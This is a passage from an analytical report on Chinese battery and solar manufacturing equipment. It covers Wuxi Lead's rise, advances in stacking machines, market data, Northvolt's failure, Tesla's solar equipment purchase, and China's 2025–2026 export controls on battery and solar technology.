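| Formation equipment | PNE Solution (Korea), Kataoka (Japan) | Hangke, Titans | Early to mid-2010s |
| Winder | Kaido, CKD (Japan), Koem (Korea) | Lead, Yinghe | 2013–2016 |
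| Filling machine | Hibar (Canada) | Lead | Mid-2010s |
| Stacker | mPlus (Korea), Manz (Germany) | Geesun, Lead | Mid- to late 2010s |
| Roll press | Ono Roll, Hitachi (Japan) | Naknor | 2015–2018 |
| Coater | Hirano Tecseed, Toray Engineering (Japan) | Haoneng, Yinghe | 2016–2019 |

Formation equipment was probably the easiest to replace. It consists of thousands of identical circuits that charge and discharge cells, so it has more in common with a power supply than with a machine tool. A factory can check each circuit with a meter, and a faulty circuit affects only the cells connected to it without stopping the line.

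Coaters probably came last, at least the wide, fast models that make electrodes for car batteries. The flow of slurry through a coater's slot rises with roughly the cube of the slot's height. Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment, the largest Chinese battery toolmaker, promises in its 2025 Hong Kong listing document that its wide coater's coating weight varies by no more than 1% either way. That means the slot's height can vary by only about a third of a percent, or 2 micrometres for a slot 0.6 millimetres high, across a metre or so of steel. Battery slurry also becomes less viscous as it flows faster, which makes the coating even more sensitive to the slot's height.

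Machines further down the production line generally cannot repair a coating fault, so buyers had good reason to stay with a coater they trusted. At 80 metres a minute, a fault that nobody notices for ten minutes spoils 800 metres of electrode. If the electrode is a metre wide and each square metre can store about 0.22 kilowatt-hours, the factory loses the material for roughly 180 kilowatt-hours of cells, enough for about three electric cars.

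Wider roll presses are also harder to build, because longer rollers bend more in the middle. Under the same load per millimetre, a roller that is 50% longer bends about five times as much (1.5⁴), so its diameter must also grow by 50% to keep it equally straight. Factories still want wide machines, since a wider press makes more electrode at the same speed. Frost & Sullivan put world sales of machines that combine a roll press and a slitter at 1.32 billion yuan in 2025. Models with rollers at least 1.2 metres wide accounted for half of that revenue, but more than 70% of new orders by value.

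Factories automated inspection later than most other steps. Until about 2015, workers checked most electrodes and cells by eye, and China's early camera systems relied on imported software. Chinese inspection systems spread through the leading battery factories between 2015 and 2019.

By 2025 the five largest suppliers of winders, stackers and filling machines were all Chinese, according to Frost & Sullivan's estimates of world sales. A Shenzhen maker of stacking machines commissioned the estimates for its Hong Kong listing application. The stacker category includes notching machines, which cut out the metal tabs that carry current from the electrode.

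| Machine | World sales in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of the five largest suppliers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winders | 7.7 | 69.4% |
| Notching and stacking machines | 7.3 | 59.1% |
| Filling machines | 3.4 | 51.4% |

Smaller Chinese companies also sold these machines, so the Chinese share of world sales must have been higher than the table shows. The Chinese share of sales within China was probably higher still, because Korean and Japanese toolmakers have long-standing customers in their own countries. Chinese factories bought 58% of the world's battery machines by value in 2025. If they also bought 58% of the winders, Chinese companies supplied at least 48% of those, even if every winder from outside the top five was foreign and went to China. Coaters are harder to judge, because the 2022 figures are counts of suppliers rather than sales.

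### How Wuxi Lead moved from capacitors to batteries

Wuxi Lead began by building machines for making capacitors, which store electric charge in phones and household appliances. Its founder, Wang Yanqing, started out as an engineer making radio components, according to Chen (2026). By 2004 the company was supplying Panasonic and TDK factories in China, Brazil and India, and in 2007 it developed its own capacitor winder to replace imported ones, according to Wuxi Lead's company history. In 2008 it set up a battery division and began working with Sony, and in 2010 it developed winding and welding machines for Sony.

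Chen writes that Wang entered batteries because he saw that making them involved some of the same basic processes as making capacitors. A common type of capacitor consists of two long plastic films with a thin metal coating, which a machine winds into a tight roll. A wound battery cell has four strips: a cathode, an anode and two separators. For both products, the winder has to unwind each strip from a reel, keep its tension steady, correct sideways drift, roll the strips around a pin, then cut them and fasten the end. Lead's engineers already knew how to do this at high speed with thin material.

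Battery electrodes are harder to wind than plastic film because their coating can crack or shed dust. Many car batteries also use flat cells, which the machine winds around a flat plate instead of a round pin. A plate 100 millimetres wide that turns steadily once a second pulls the electrode strips at about 0.3 metres a second when it is at right angles to their path, but barely pulls them a quarter of a turn later, when it is parallel to it. To keep the tension from rising and falling twice in every turn, the winder has to vary the plate's speed or take up the slack with a moving roller.

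In a cell with one metal tab per turn of the electrode, the tabs must also line up so that a welder can join them. Each turn is slightly longer than the last because the roll gets thicker, so the tabs must be spaced further and further apart. If each turn should add 0.3 millimetres to the radius but the material is 1% thicker than expected, the radius is off by only 3 micrometres after one turn. But the errors in length add up, and by the thirtieth turn the tab is nearly 9 millimetres out of place (2π × 0.003 × 465, where 465 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 30). The winder therefore needs to measure the strips and adjust as it goes, or work with electrodes of very even thickness.

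Lead developed a stacker and a filling machine in 2011, and a winder for electric car batteries in 2013. It still needed formation equipment to supply a complete line, and in 2017 it bought Zhuhai Titans New Power, one of the Chinese companies that made that equipment. By September 2024 Lead had delivered more than 110 complete battery lines.

Chinese solar toolmakers learned much of their trade in Chinese factories, but Lead learned partly from Panasonic and Sony in its early years. Working for Sony showed Lead what an experienced battery maker required before China had a large electric car industry. This suggests that nearby Chinese customers alone may not have been enough to create a toolmaker like Lead, although they were essential to its later growth.

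### Developing machines with CATL

The Chinese government made electric car batteries a strategic industry around 2010. CATL, founded in 2011 and now the world's largest battery maker, named Lead a core supplier in 2014. Chen reports that CATL's orders helped Lead's revenue grow by more than 70% the next year.

Lead describes its joint development with leading customers only in general terms. Its engineers join the customer's research on a new cell early, so that the two companies can develop the cell and the machine together. A change that is easy to make on a drawing may be expensive once the machine is built. If chemists want a thicker electrode, for example, the toolmaker can wind a sample and see whether the coating cracks before the customer settles the cell's dimensions.

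The Shenzhen stacking-machine maker says that on an ordinary order its developers meet the customer regularly during the month or so they spend on the design, and that installing and adjusting the finished machine at the customer's plant takes at least six months. At the end of 2025 the company had 320 people in sales and service, of whom only 12 looked for customers. The other 308 mainly installed and adjusted machines, so they were well placed to find out what went wrong in daily use.

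Lead's patents also suggest that it makes many small improvements. Of the 2,753 Chinese patents it held in September 2024, 2,261 were utility models, which protect minor technical changes and receive less scrutiny than invention patents. Only 416 were invention patents. But many Chinese companies have a similar mix, partly because utility models are quick to obtain.

Close ties made Lead dependent on a few customers. Its largest customer, probably CATL, provided 40% of its revenue in 2022, and the five largest provided 74%. In the first nine months of 2024, those shares were down to 19% and 50%.

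A toolmaker can also lose money on a customer's changes. In a company disclosure printed by the China Securities Journal (2026), another battery toolmaker explains why it lost money on two orders for a customer's first project at a new site. It had accepted a very low margin for strategic reasons. The design then changed many times, so the work took longer and materials and wages went over budget. The toolmaker wrote off 37 million yuan, or 21% of what it had spent on the unfinished machines. It may hope to earn the money back if the customer orders more lines.

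### How stacking became faster

The Shenzhen company reports that its stackers took 0.6 seconds per sheet in 2016 and 0.1 seconds in 2026. In the usual Z-fold design, a continuous strip of separator zigzags across a table. Suction arms place a cathode on the separator, the separator folds over it, and the arms place an anode on top. The machine has to pick up each sheet, photograph its edges, correct its position and angle, put it down, and hold the stack still while the separator folds again.

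Moving the same arm six times faster would take 36 times the acceleration. An arm that speeds up for half its journey and brakes for the other half needs an acceleration of 4d/t², where d is the distance and t the time. Carrying a sheet 0.3 metres in 0.6 seconds takes 3.3 metres per second squared, about a third of gravity. Doing it in 0.1 seconds takes 120 metres per second squared, about twelve times gravity. The sheet could bend or slide under the suction cups, and the arm would still be vibrating when it put the sheet down. The separator would also have to change direction more sharply, which could stretch it.

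Toolmakers therefore let several arms work at once. The Shenzhen company started with machines that had one stacking station and later built machines with several. Four stations that each take 0.4 seconds per sheet would together average 0.1 seconds per sheet, and each arm would need to accelerate at only 7.5 metres per second squared. The company calls 0.1 seconds its "overall" stacking speed, so the figure is probably for several stations working in parallel.

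It also combined cutting and stacking. Older lines punched sheets out with a metal die, piled them up, carried them to the stacker and separated them again. Each transfer took time and could chip a coating or pick up two sheets at once. The newer machine cuts the electrode with a laser and passes each sheet directly to the stack. This removes several transfers and the die, which makes dust as it wears out.

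The need for accuracy limits how fast toolmakers can make the machines run. The anode must extend slightly beyond the cathode on every side, or lithium metal may build up at the edge during charging and cause a short circuit. Lead's machine takes 0.116 seconds per sheet and keeps the layers aligned to within 0.2 millimetres. Cutting, measuring, placing and folding all contribute to the misalignment. If each adds an independent error of 0.1 millimetres, the total is typically 0.2 (0.1 × √4). Halving just one of them reduces the total only to 0.18, so engineers have to improve the whole machine. The camera also needs a short exposure. A sheet moving at a metre a second travels 0.1 millimetres in a ten-thousandth of a second, so a longer exposure would blur its edge by more than half the permitted error.

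A faster stacker raises output by less than the time per sheet suggests, because it also has to remove each finished cell and start the next, which takes about 5 seconds on Lead's machine. A cell with 200 sheets would therefore take 125 seconds at the 2016 speed and 25 seconds at the 2026 speed, so each machine would make cells five times faster, although it stacks each sheet six times faster. A line producing a cell every 5 seconds would need 25 of the old machines or five of the new ones.

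In 2023 Lead reported that its cutting and stacking machine took less than 0.35 seconds per sheet, and by February 2025 it reported 0.116 seconds. More stations or a different way of counting could explain such a large change better than small improvements to one arm. Frost & Sullivan found that only three suppliers could mass-produce stackers with a speed of 0.1 seconds at the end of 2025.

Faster machines helped stacking compete with winding, a more mature process. Frost & Sullivan estimated that manufacturers stacked about 35% of batteries in 2025. It expected the share to reach 55% by 2030, partly because makers of very large cells for energy storage almost always stack them. World sales of notching and stacking machines tripled between 2020 and 2025, from 2.4 to 7.3 billion yuan, while sales of winders doubled.

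### The equipment market and the slump of 2024

Frost & Sullivan's figures for battery equipment measure toolmakers' revenue, in billions of yuan. The figures for China cover sales to factories there, including sales by foreign toolmakers.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 27.0 | 43.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 49.7 | 63.2 |
| China | 19.1 | 30.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 36.9 |
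| China's share | 71% | 70% | 70% | 64% | 57% | 58% |

Another toolmaker's 2026 listing document also relies on Frost & Sullivan but puts the world market at only 58.3 billion yuan in 2025. That estimate excludes machines for consumer batteries, such as those in phones, and this probably explains most of the difference. By the same definition, the market was worth 6.4 billion yuan in 2015.

Sales of machines fell by 28% in 2024 although battery shipments rose by 26%, the same pattern as in the solar glut. Between 2020 and 2025, shipments grew sevenfold, from 323 to 2,279 GWh, while sales of machines only a little more than doubled, partly because machines became cheaper per GWh of capacity.

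New orders show the slump in China more clearly than revenue, which lags behind them. Frost & Sullivan estimated that Chinese factories ordered machines worth 20.2 billion yuan in 2024, less than the 28.2 billion yuan of revenue that toolmakers booked there. Outside China, new orders were worth 39.1 billion yuan, compared with revenue of 21.5 billion yuan.

Lead's results followed the market. The table combines figures from its listing document, Chen and Quartr's *Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment (300450) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The 2024 revenue figures are calculated from the 2025 growth rates.

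| Wuxi Lead (billion yuan) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total revenue | 13.8 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.4 |
| Revenue from battery machines | 9.9 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| Net profit | 2.32 | 1.77 | 0.27 | 1.56 |

In the first nine months of 2024, Lead's gross margin on battery machines was 39.3%, almost the same as a year earlier, so falling prices do not seem to have caused the drop in profit. But total revenue fell by 31% while research spending stayed at about 1.27 billion yuan, so research took up 14% of revenue, up from 10%. Lead also set aside 516 million yuan for bills that customers might not pay, up from 332 million, and its operations used 2.8 billion yuan in cash. Its profit for those nine months was 587 million yuan, so it must have lost about 320 million in the last quarter.

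By then Lead was already winning orders again. Frost & Sullivan put its share of the world's battery equipment orders in 2024 at 22.4%, or about 13.3 billion yuan, which was 1.7 times its revenue from battery machines that year. In the first half of 2025, total revenue then rose 15% from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment (300450) H1 2025 earnings summary* (2025), and in the second half it rose about 28%. Operations brought in 4.96 billion yuan in cash over the year. However, revenue from battery machines was 25% below its 2023 level.

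Battery toolmakers recovered while solar toolmakers were still losing orders, because battery makers had less spare capacity. Battery factories shipped about 76% of what they could have made in 2025, whereas demand for solar cells equalled only 56% of that industry's capacity. The three largest battery makers used more than 90% of their capacity. China's battery industry increased its investment by nearly 30% that year, and some manufacturers had orders into 2027.

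Lead used the recovery to list its shares in Hong Kong in February 2026, in a sale worth $630 million, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm that advised on it. Just before the listing, Lead was worth 87 billion yuan at its Shenzhen share price, according to The Standard's *Wuxi Lead opens Hong Kong IPO at nearly 27pc discount*. That is about 56 times its 2025 profit, so investors evidently expected much more growth. Frost & Sullivan forecast that the world market would reach 80.9 billion yuan in 2026, and the bank Nomura expected Lead's orders to keep growing that year. But the toolmaker in the China Securities Journal had two projects on hold because of American tariffs and legislation, and had written off about half the value of the machines.

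By revenue, Lead had 15.5% of the world market in 2024 (7.7 ÷ 49.7) and 19% of the Chinese market. Its share of Chinese orders that year was 34.1%, probably because it won an unusually large part of the few orders available.

Lead's claim to more than 65% of world shipments of both winders and stackers in 2024 is harder to believe. In Frost & Sullivan's ranking for 2025, a company whose description matches Lead has only a 23% share of revenue from winders and a 25% share from notching and stacking machines. If Lead had sold 65% of the winders but earned 23% of the revenue, its average price would have been about a sixth of its competitors', which is very unlikely for a company with a gross margin near 40%. The shipment figure probably covers a narrower group of machines or suppliers.

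### Dry coating and solid-state batteries

Chinese toolmakers caught up with Japanese and Korean companies on machines that those companies already sold. Dry coating and solid-state batteries need new machines, and no country's toolmakers have long experience with them in mass production.

Dry coating makes electrodes without solvent, so the production line does not need a long drying oven. The machine mixes the active powder with a binder that stretches into fine, sticky fibres, presses the mixture into a film between rollers and bonds the film to metal foil. The rollers have to make the film even because dry powder does not spread out by itself, as wet slurry somewhat does. The film must also be strong enough not to tear before it reaches the foil.

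Lead won a prize for its dry coater at InterBattery, a Korean trade fair. The machine makes electrodes up to a metre wide, and one line can supply 5–8 GWh of batteries a year, according to Tiger Brokers' *LEAD Intelligent Dry Coating Equipment Wins InterBattery Equipment Award*. At 0.22 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the line would have to run at about 43 to 69 metres a minute, day and night. Good wet coaters run at 80 to 100, so the dry machine's main attraction is its lower cost. Lead says the machine cuts energy use by more than 35% and material and manufacturing costs by about 20%. A customer can confirm these savings only by running the line long enough to see how much electrode it wastes.

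Western and Korean companies are also working on the dry-electrode process. In 2019 Tesla bought Maxwell Technologies, an American developer of dry electrodes unrelated to the Suzhou solar-machine maker of the same name. Volkswagen's battery company has worked with the German printing-press maker Koenig & Bauer on a dry coater, and the Korean coater maker PNT is also developing dry-process machines. But in 2024 Lead delivered a dry coater for solid-state batteries to a leading Korean battery maker, reversing the trade of the 2000s, when China imported battery machines from Korea.

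Solid-state batteries replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid, which changes much of the production line. The factory no longer needs to fill the cells with liquid, but it has to make a thin, even layer of solid electrolyte. Because the electrolyte is brittle, manufacturers stack the layers instead of winding them. They then press the layers together hard enough to leave few gaps between the particles. At 500 megapascals, a typical pressure in laboratory work, pressing a 10-by-20-centimetre cell takes a force equal to the weight of about 1,000 tonnes. Quintus of Sweden and Kobe Steel of Japan have long made presses that apply such pressures through a fluid, mainly for metal and ceramic parts. These presses work in batches, so a battery factory would need many of them or a faster design.

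Lead sells machines for most of these steps. Wuxi Lead (2025) lists equipment for dry electrodes, electrolyte layers and densification (the squeezing step). The company says it delivered the world's first complete line for all-solid-state car batteries, and that customers in Europe, America, Japan and Korea have bought its solid-state machines and placed repeat orders. Repeat orders are better evidence than a first delivery because the customer has already tried the machine. Chen cites a Citi estimate that solid-state equipment brought Lead 400–500 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or 6–8% of its revenue.

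Frost & Sullivan valued the world market for solid-state battery equipment at 1.9 billion yuan in 2024 and expected it to reach 26.9 billion by 2029. Lead has a strong early position, but the market is still small and most of the lines so far are for trial production. Lead and its Chinese competitors improved their winders and stackers by watching them run in large factories. Toyota and Samsung SDI also plan to produce solid-state batteries, and if they reach mass production first, their Japanese and Korean suppliers could gain that experience before Lead does.

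## Sales of complete lines abroad and China's export controls

Factories outside China now buy Chinese machines for much the same reasons that Chinese companies once bought German and Japanese ones. In 2022 the Indian conglomerate Reliance ordered eight heterojunction lines from Maxwell, with a combined annual capacity of 4.8 GW. Governments in India, the United States and Europe support local factories partly to reduce dependence on Chinese panels and batteries, but many of those factories depend on Chinese machines.

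### How much Chinese toolmakers sell abroad

The market for battery machines has grown faster outside China than inside it. According to Frost & Sullivan, toolmakers' revenue from factories outside China more than tripled, from 7.9 billion yuan in 2020 to 26.3 billion in 2025, while their revenue from factories in China roughly doubled. These totals include sales by Japanese, Korean and European toolmakers, so Chinese exports were smaller.

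Subtracting Wuxi Lead's business in China, calculated from its market shares there, from its worldwide totals gives a rough estimate of its exports.

| Wuxi Lead's battery machines, 2024 (billion yuan) | Revenue | New orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factories in China | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Factories elsewhere | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Total | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| Share from elsewhere | 30% | 48% |

Orders usually become revenue a year or two later, so the foreign share of Lead's revenue has probably risen since 2024. However, some of the customers abroad are Chinese. A winder that Lead ships to CATL's factory in Hungary is an export, but it equips a Chinese company rather than a European one.

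Exports of solar machines are harder to measure because they share a customs heading with chip machines. Foreign orders became more important to solar toolmakers after 2023, mainly because orders at home collapsed.

### Northvolt's first factory

A buyer that cannot yet run its machines well may produce very little with them. Northvolt, a Swedish start-up founded by former Tesla executives, agreed in January 2019 to buy about 1.9 billion yuan of battery machines from Wuxi Lead. Its factory in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, made its first cell at the end of 2021. In 2023 the factory produced about 0.08 GWh, or 0.5% of its nominal annual capacity of 16 GWh. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

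Even with a good machine, a factory's engineers have to work out many settings themselves. A coater can keep the coating weight steady, but they still have to find the speed and drying temperature that suit their slurry, and adjust them when a new batch of powder behaves differently. Losses also add up along the line. If a cell goes through ten steps and each spoils 1% of what enters it, about 90% of the cells come out good (0.99¹⁰), compared with about 60% if each step spoils 5%.

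Soaking, formation and ageing can take three weeks, so a coating fault that escapes the earlier tests may appear only then. During those three weeks, a 16 GWh factory running at full capacity would have started another 920 MWh of cells, more than eleven times what Northvolt made in all of 2023. Engineers who have seen the fault before might recognise it at the coater.

Northvolt had few such engineers nearby, and pandemic travel restrictions made it hard for Asian suppliers to send theirs while the factory was installing its first lines. A battery maker in China can get help from its toolmakers much more easily. Northvolt also started on a very large scale, whereas Suntech had learned on a small solar cell line before paying for bigger ones.

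CATL's founder, Robin Zeng, said in 2024 that European battery makers, his competitors, had the wrong design, the wrong process and the wrong equipment. The complaint about equipment does not fit Northvolt very well, since Lead supplied both Northvolt and CATL and was a core supplier to CATL, although the two battery makers may have bought different models. Northvolt also tried to make its own cathode material in Skellefteå while planning factories in Germany and Canada, so a shortage of experienced engineers explains only part of its failure.

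### Tesla's plan for 100 GW

Tesla's solar plans are much larger than Reliance's. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla and SpaceX would make solar panels in the United States, starting from raw materials. Tesla's job postings gave a target of 100 GW by the end of 2028, according to StratNews Global's *Tesla Eyes $2.9B China Equipment Deal To Power U.S. Solar Push*, which is based on Reuters reporting. Trivium China's *Tesla turns to China in solar push* (2026) gives the target as 100 GW for the two companies together, but 东方财富网's *中国拟对12项光伏技术出口管制* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper, gives 100 GW for each. Even a combined 100 GW is about a sixth of world demand for solar cells in 2025. Tesla's existing panel factory, in Buffalo, can make only 0.3 GW a year.

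In March 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla wanted to buy Chinese machines for making cells and panels, worth an estimated 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). That is more than S.C New Energy's revenue in 2025. Maxwell was a leading contender for the order, and S.C New Energy and Laplace were other possible suppliers. Reuters' sources said the Chinese companies were to deliver before the autumn, and two of the sources said the machines would go to Texas. The value, the suppliers and the delivery date all come from anonymous sources, and Tesla, the three toolmakers and China's commerce ministry did not respond to Reuters.

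American trade policy favoured the purchase. Tariffs protect solar manufacturers in the United States from cheap imported panels, but in 2024 the US government exempted machines for making solar products. It later extended the exemption to 10 November 2026, so machines delivered before the autumn would have been exempt.

PVTIME's *Tesla Advances 100GW Solar Goal with Texas Factory* reports that on 31 March China's commerce ministry approved Maxwell's export of turnkey heterojunction lines and screen printers to Tesla and SpaceX, but it cites no document or official. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported only that Maxwell was seeking approval. The legal basis is also uncertain, because China's catalogue of controlled export technologies did not yet cover heterojunction lines. The ministry may have acted informally or under another rule.

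Officials were soon discussing tighter limits. 东方财富网 cites trade press reports that planning officials in several provinces and cities urgently called in local solar toolmakers in early April to ask about their exports. The commerce ministry then consulted toolmakers and panel makers about controls. Huang's *How China’s HJT curb accelerates domestic consolidation and redefines solar competition* described in May a reported plan for rules aimed at heterojunction equipment. This timing is a reason to treat the reported approval of Maxwell's exports with caution, though the ministry could have approved those exports and still wanted to restrict later ones.

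Tesla chose a site in Brookshire, near Houston, where it plans to grow ingots, cut wafers and make cells and panels. PVTIME puts the investment at more than $250 million. If that figure is about right, it is less than a tenth of the reported machine purchase and probably covers only the building work or a first phase. Tesla would also need crystal pullers and wire saws, which were not part of the purchase Reuters described in March.

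There is little evidence of deliveries. In October, AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026), a Reuters report, still described possible Chinese curbs as a threat to Tesla's plans. 东方财富网 wrote that the plans had given toolmakers hope of orders, but it mentioned no completed deliveries. If most of the machines had reached Texas by the autumn, new controls would have mattered less, although Tesla would still have needed spare parts, upgrades and engineers.

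A large order will show up late in toolmakers' revenue, because they book a sale only when the customer accepts the equipment. Customer deposits should show it sooner. If S.C New Energy had won a third of the 20 billion yuan and collected 30% in advance, its deposits would have risen by 2 billion yuan. They barely changed between December 2025 and March 2026, so it had probably not received such a payment by then, though it could still have signed a contract later.

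### The battery rules of 2025

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. On 15 July 2025 the government added methods of making lithium carbonate, lithium hydroxide and two cathode materials, lithium iron phosphate (LFP) and a version containing manganese (LMFP). The restrictions took effect immediately, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). They concerned battery materials, so a toolmaker could still sell a winder abroad without a licence.

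China next moved to control exports of machines, under separate rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. On 9 October 2025 it announced that exporters would need licences for winders, stackers, filling machines, hot presses, and formation and grading equipment. The rules also covered battery cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram and equipment for making some electrode materials. They were due to take effect on 8 November, but China suspended them the day before as part of a trade truce with the United States.

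The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. Unless Beijing extended it, toolmakers have since needed licences to export these machines. The suspension did not cover the July restrictions on cathode and lithium technology.

### The solar proposal of October 2026

China had tried to restrict exports of solar technology once before. A draft of 30 December 2022 would have required export licences for some wafer technology, including large wafers and black silicon. According to CITIC Securities' *限制出口与新行业规范同步征求意见* (2026), companies objected that the technology was not very hard to develop and that manufacturers abroad were already working on alternatives. The Tsinghua University economist Bai Chong'en also objected, as Chinascope's *China to Limit the Export of Solar Technology* reports. The final catalogue, published almost a year later, left out the solar technologies, as the law firm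 Hogan Lovells confirms.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed going much further by adding 12 solar technologies to the catalogue, along with AI and biomedical technologies (商务部, 2026). CITIC Securities counts five proposed bans and seven restrictions.

| Stage | Ban on exports | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Fluidised-bed hydrochlorination, for lines making at least 250,000 tonnes of trichlorosilane a year; silane fluidised beds, for lines of at least 20,000 tonnes a year | Polysilicon lines of at least 30,000 tonnes a year; deposition furnaces that each make at least 800 tonnes a year |
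| Wafers | Wafers no more than 70 micrometres thick | Ingot pulling; ingot machining; ultra-thin large wafers |
| Cells | Edge passivation; perovskite and tandem cells | High-efficiency TOPCon and back-contact cells; certain heterojunction cells |

In a silane fluidised bed, silicon grows on small grains suspended in a stream of gas. This takes less energy than growing it on hot rods. Hydrochlorination makes trichlorosilane, the gas used in the usual hot-rod process.

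The polysilicon thresholds are close to the size of China's most modern plants. Lü Jinbiao, an energy specialist quoted by 东方财富网, says Chinese companies increased annual output from thousands of tonnes to 30,000 per production line, and from tens of tonnes to 800 per furnace. A foreign buyer could stay below the thresholds by ordering more, smaller lines, but would probably pay more per tonne of capacity. The wafer ban's thickness limit is less than half the thickness of an ordinary wafer.

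The heterojunction rule covers cells made on P-type wafers, which contain boron and withstand radiation better than the wafers in most heterojunction panels. It applies if the best cell reaches 23% efficiency under sunlight at ground level or 20.5% under sunlight in space. The threshold for space is lower because silicon uses a smaller share of the light there. Sunlight is stronger in space, however, so a 20.5% cell would produce about 279 watts per square metre there (1,361 × 0.205), compared with 230 watts for a 23% cell in the standard test on the ground.

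According to 东方财富网, the P-type condition suggests that the rule is aimed at satellites. If so, Tesla might still buy heterojunction lines for ordinary panels without a licence, while SpaceX might need one to buy lines for its satellites. But the same coating machines could probably work on either kind of wafer, so officials would have to decide whether the wafer, the process recipe or the machine's possible uses matter most.

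### Machines, installation and registration

The proposal covers machines as well as know-how. CITIC Securities counts 17 types of equipment, including crystal pullers, slicing machines, boron diffusion furnaces and the PECVD, LPCVD and ALD machines that deposit films on cells. CITIC's examples do not include screen printers, although Reuters' sources had said in March that printing lines would need export approval.

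The rules cover a machine of a listed type only if it contains technology above the thresholds, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson in *对于拟增列的光伏技术，主要有哪些考虑？* (2026). Exporters would also need a licence to install, adjust, improve or upgrade a production line when that work transfers controlled technology. A toolmaker might therefore deliver a furnace legally but need permission long afterwards to send engineers with a better process. *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) notes that finished panels stay outside the controls.

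Exporters had to register covered exports from the day of the announcement. Registration also applies to exports already under way, so it could cover part of a large order such as Tesla's. The exporter reports the buyer, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value. The government learns about each deal, but registration alone gives it less power to refuse one than a licensing system would.

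The end of consultation on 15 November did not automatically bring the bans or licences into force. The registration rule lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the Ministry of Commerce set no date for that. The battery restrictions took about six months to finalise in 2025, and the catalogue drafted in December 2022 took almost a year. At a similar pace, the solar rules would become final between April and October 2027. The ministries could still change the rules or drop some of them, as they did in 2023.

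### Who would gain from the controls

The ministry's main argument for the controls is national security. Its spokesperson pointed to the growing use of solar technology in space, defence, unmanned equipment and sensitive infrastructure. This is a stronger reason to control radiation-resistant heterojunction cells and perovskite tandems than very large polysilicon plants, most of whose output goes into ordinary panels.

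China's solar industry association makes a more openly commercial case for the controls in *光伏技术出口管控并非设置“拦路虎”* (2026). Some countries require foreign companies to share their core processes when they build a factory, but bar them from owning a majority of it. The association fears that this will reduce Chinese manufacturers' profits and erode their technical lead. By its figures, China had 95.3% of the world's polysilicon capacity, 96.4% of wafer capacity, 90.3% of cell capacity and 76.2% of panel capacity in 2025. The association adds that the government normally approves legitimate applications to export technology. This applies only to the seven restricted technologies, since companies could not get a licence for the five that the draft would ban.

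The industry's history gives Beijing some reason to worry about selling complete lines abroad. German and American toolmakers sold machines to inexperienced Chinese solar companies, which then took much of the market from German and American panel makers. But those Chinese companies also had cheap finance, local government support and returning scientists, advantages that a new factory abroad may not have.

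In February 2026, United Solar opened a polysilicon plant in Oman that had been planned in 2023 and could make 100,000 tonnes a year. According to Lü, Chinese companies supplied the machines, design and engineering, and Chinese staff ran the plant. It still stopped production because its costs were too high. The polysilicon glut may explain much of this, so the plant could restart if prices recover. But its owners were not competitive even though they had acquired far more Chinese know-how than Northvolt had.

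Tan Youru, an analyst at BloombergNEF, also thinks that foreign manufacturers would find it very hard to catch up. He told The Paper that production experience, energy costs and skilled workers matter as well as machines, and that India and the United States still lack enough cell and wafer capacity. If he is right, stricter controls would protect Chinese panel makers less than supporters of the controls expect, because most foreign factories would struggle even without them.

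Toolmakers have more to lose from export controls. Their sales at home fell when manufacturers stopped expanding, and Tesla's factories could replace some of that business. But the factories would take a large customer from Chinese panel makers and might later compete with them elsewhere. Trivium China predicted in March that Beijing might restrict exports of solar machines for this reason. Chen Gang, chairman of the Chinese cell maker Aiko, supports the controls but concedes in *让地球更清洁，行业更健康* (2026) that they may hurt toolmakers in the short term. Aiko would benefit from weaker foreign competition and has no machine sales to lose.

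The effect on toolmakers would depend on how readily the government grants licences. A ban on edge passivation technology could stop Laplace from selling some of its edge-repair machines abroad, and S.C New Energy's perovskite lines would also face a ban. Neither company could make up for lost foreign sales by selling more TOPCon lines in China, where cell makers already have too many.

New standards for Chinese factories might bring toolmakers some upgrade orders. On the same day as the export proposal, the industry ministry published draft standards saying that new TOPCon lines should average at least 26.2% efficiency and existing lines 25.3%. The average TOPCon cell was about 25.4% efficient in 2024, so many older lines would be close to the minimum or below it. CITIC Securities sees the two policies as complementary, because the export controls would slow the growth of factories abroad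 and the standards would push outdated factories in China to close. The standards would help toolmakers only if manufacturers upgraded old lines instead of shutting them.

CITIC also argues that controls make more sense now than in 2022, because the main cell technologies have matured and China has a clear lead. But mature technology is also easier to copy. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported analysts' concern that restrictions could hinder Chinese companies' plans to build factories abroad. The same concern could arise again, since a Chinese panel maker might need a licence to bring its best process to its own plant in Southeast Asia.

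China's proposed export controls could delay new ingot and wafer plants in India and raise their costs, according to the credit rating agency India Ratings, cited in EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026). Companies that have already secured their machines may be less affected. Since June 2026, India has required many solar projects to use cells from an approved list of manufacturers, which gives local companies a reason to expand just as the machines may become harder to get. AsiaOne reports that Beijing had already curbed exports of solar manufacturing technology to India.

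Buyers could order less advanced Chinese machines, which Tan expects to remain available. These would make less efficient cells, but that need not ruin a project. If cells are 25% efficient instead of 26%, the same number of wafers yields about 4% less power, which a factory protected by high tariffs might accept.

It could also turn to Semco in France or VON ARDENNE in Germany, or help an Indian toolmaker develop its first machines. That toolmaker would need customers willing to let its engineers adjust the machines on a working production line, as Trina and other manufacturers did for Maxwell. Chinese export controls would give foreign factories more reason to take that risk, particularly if licences took many months or the government refused them without warning.

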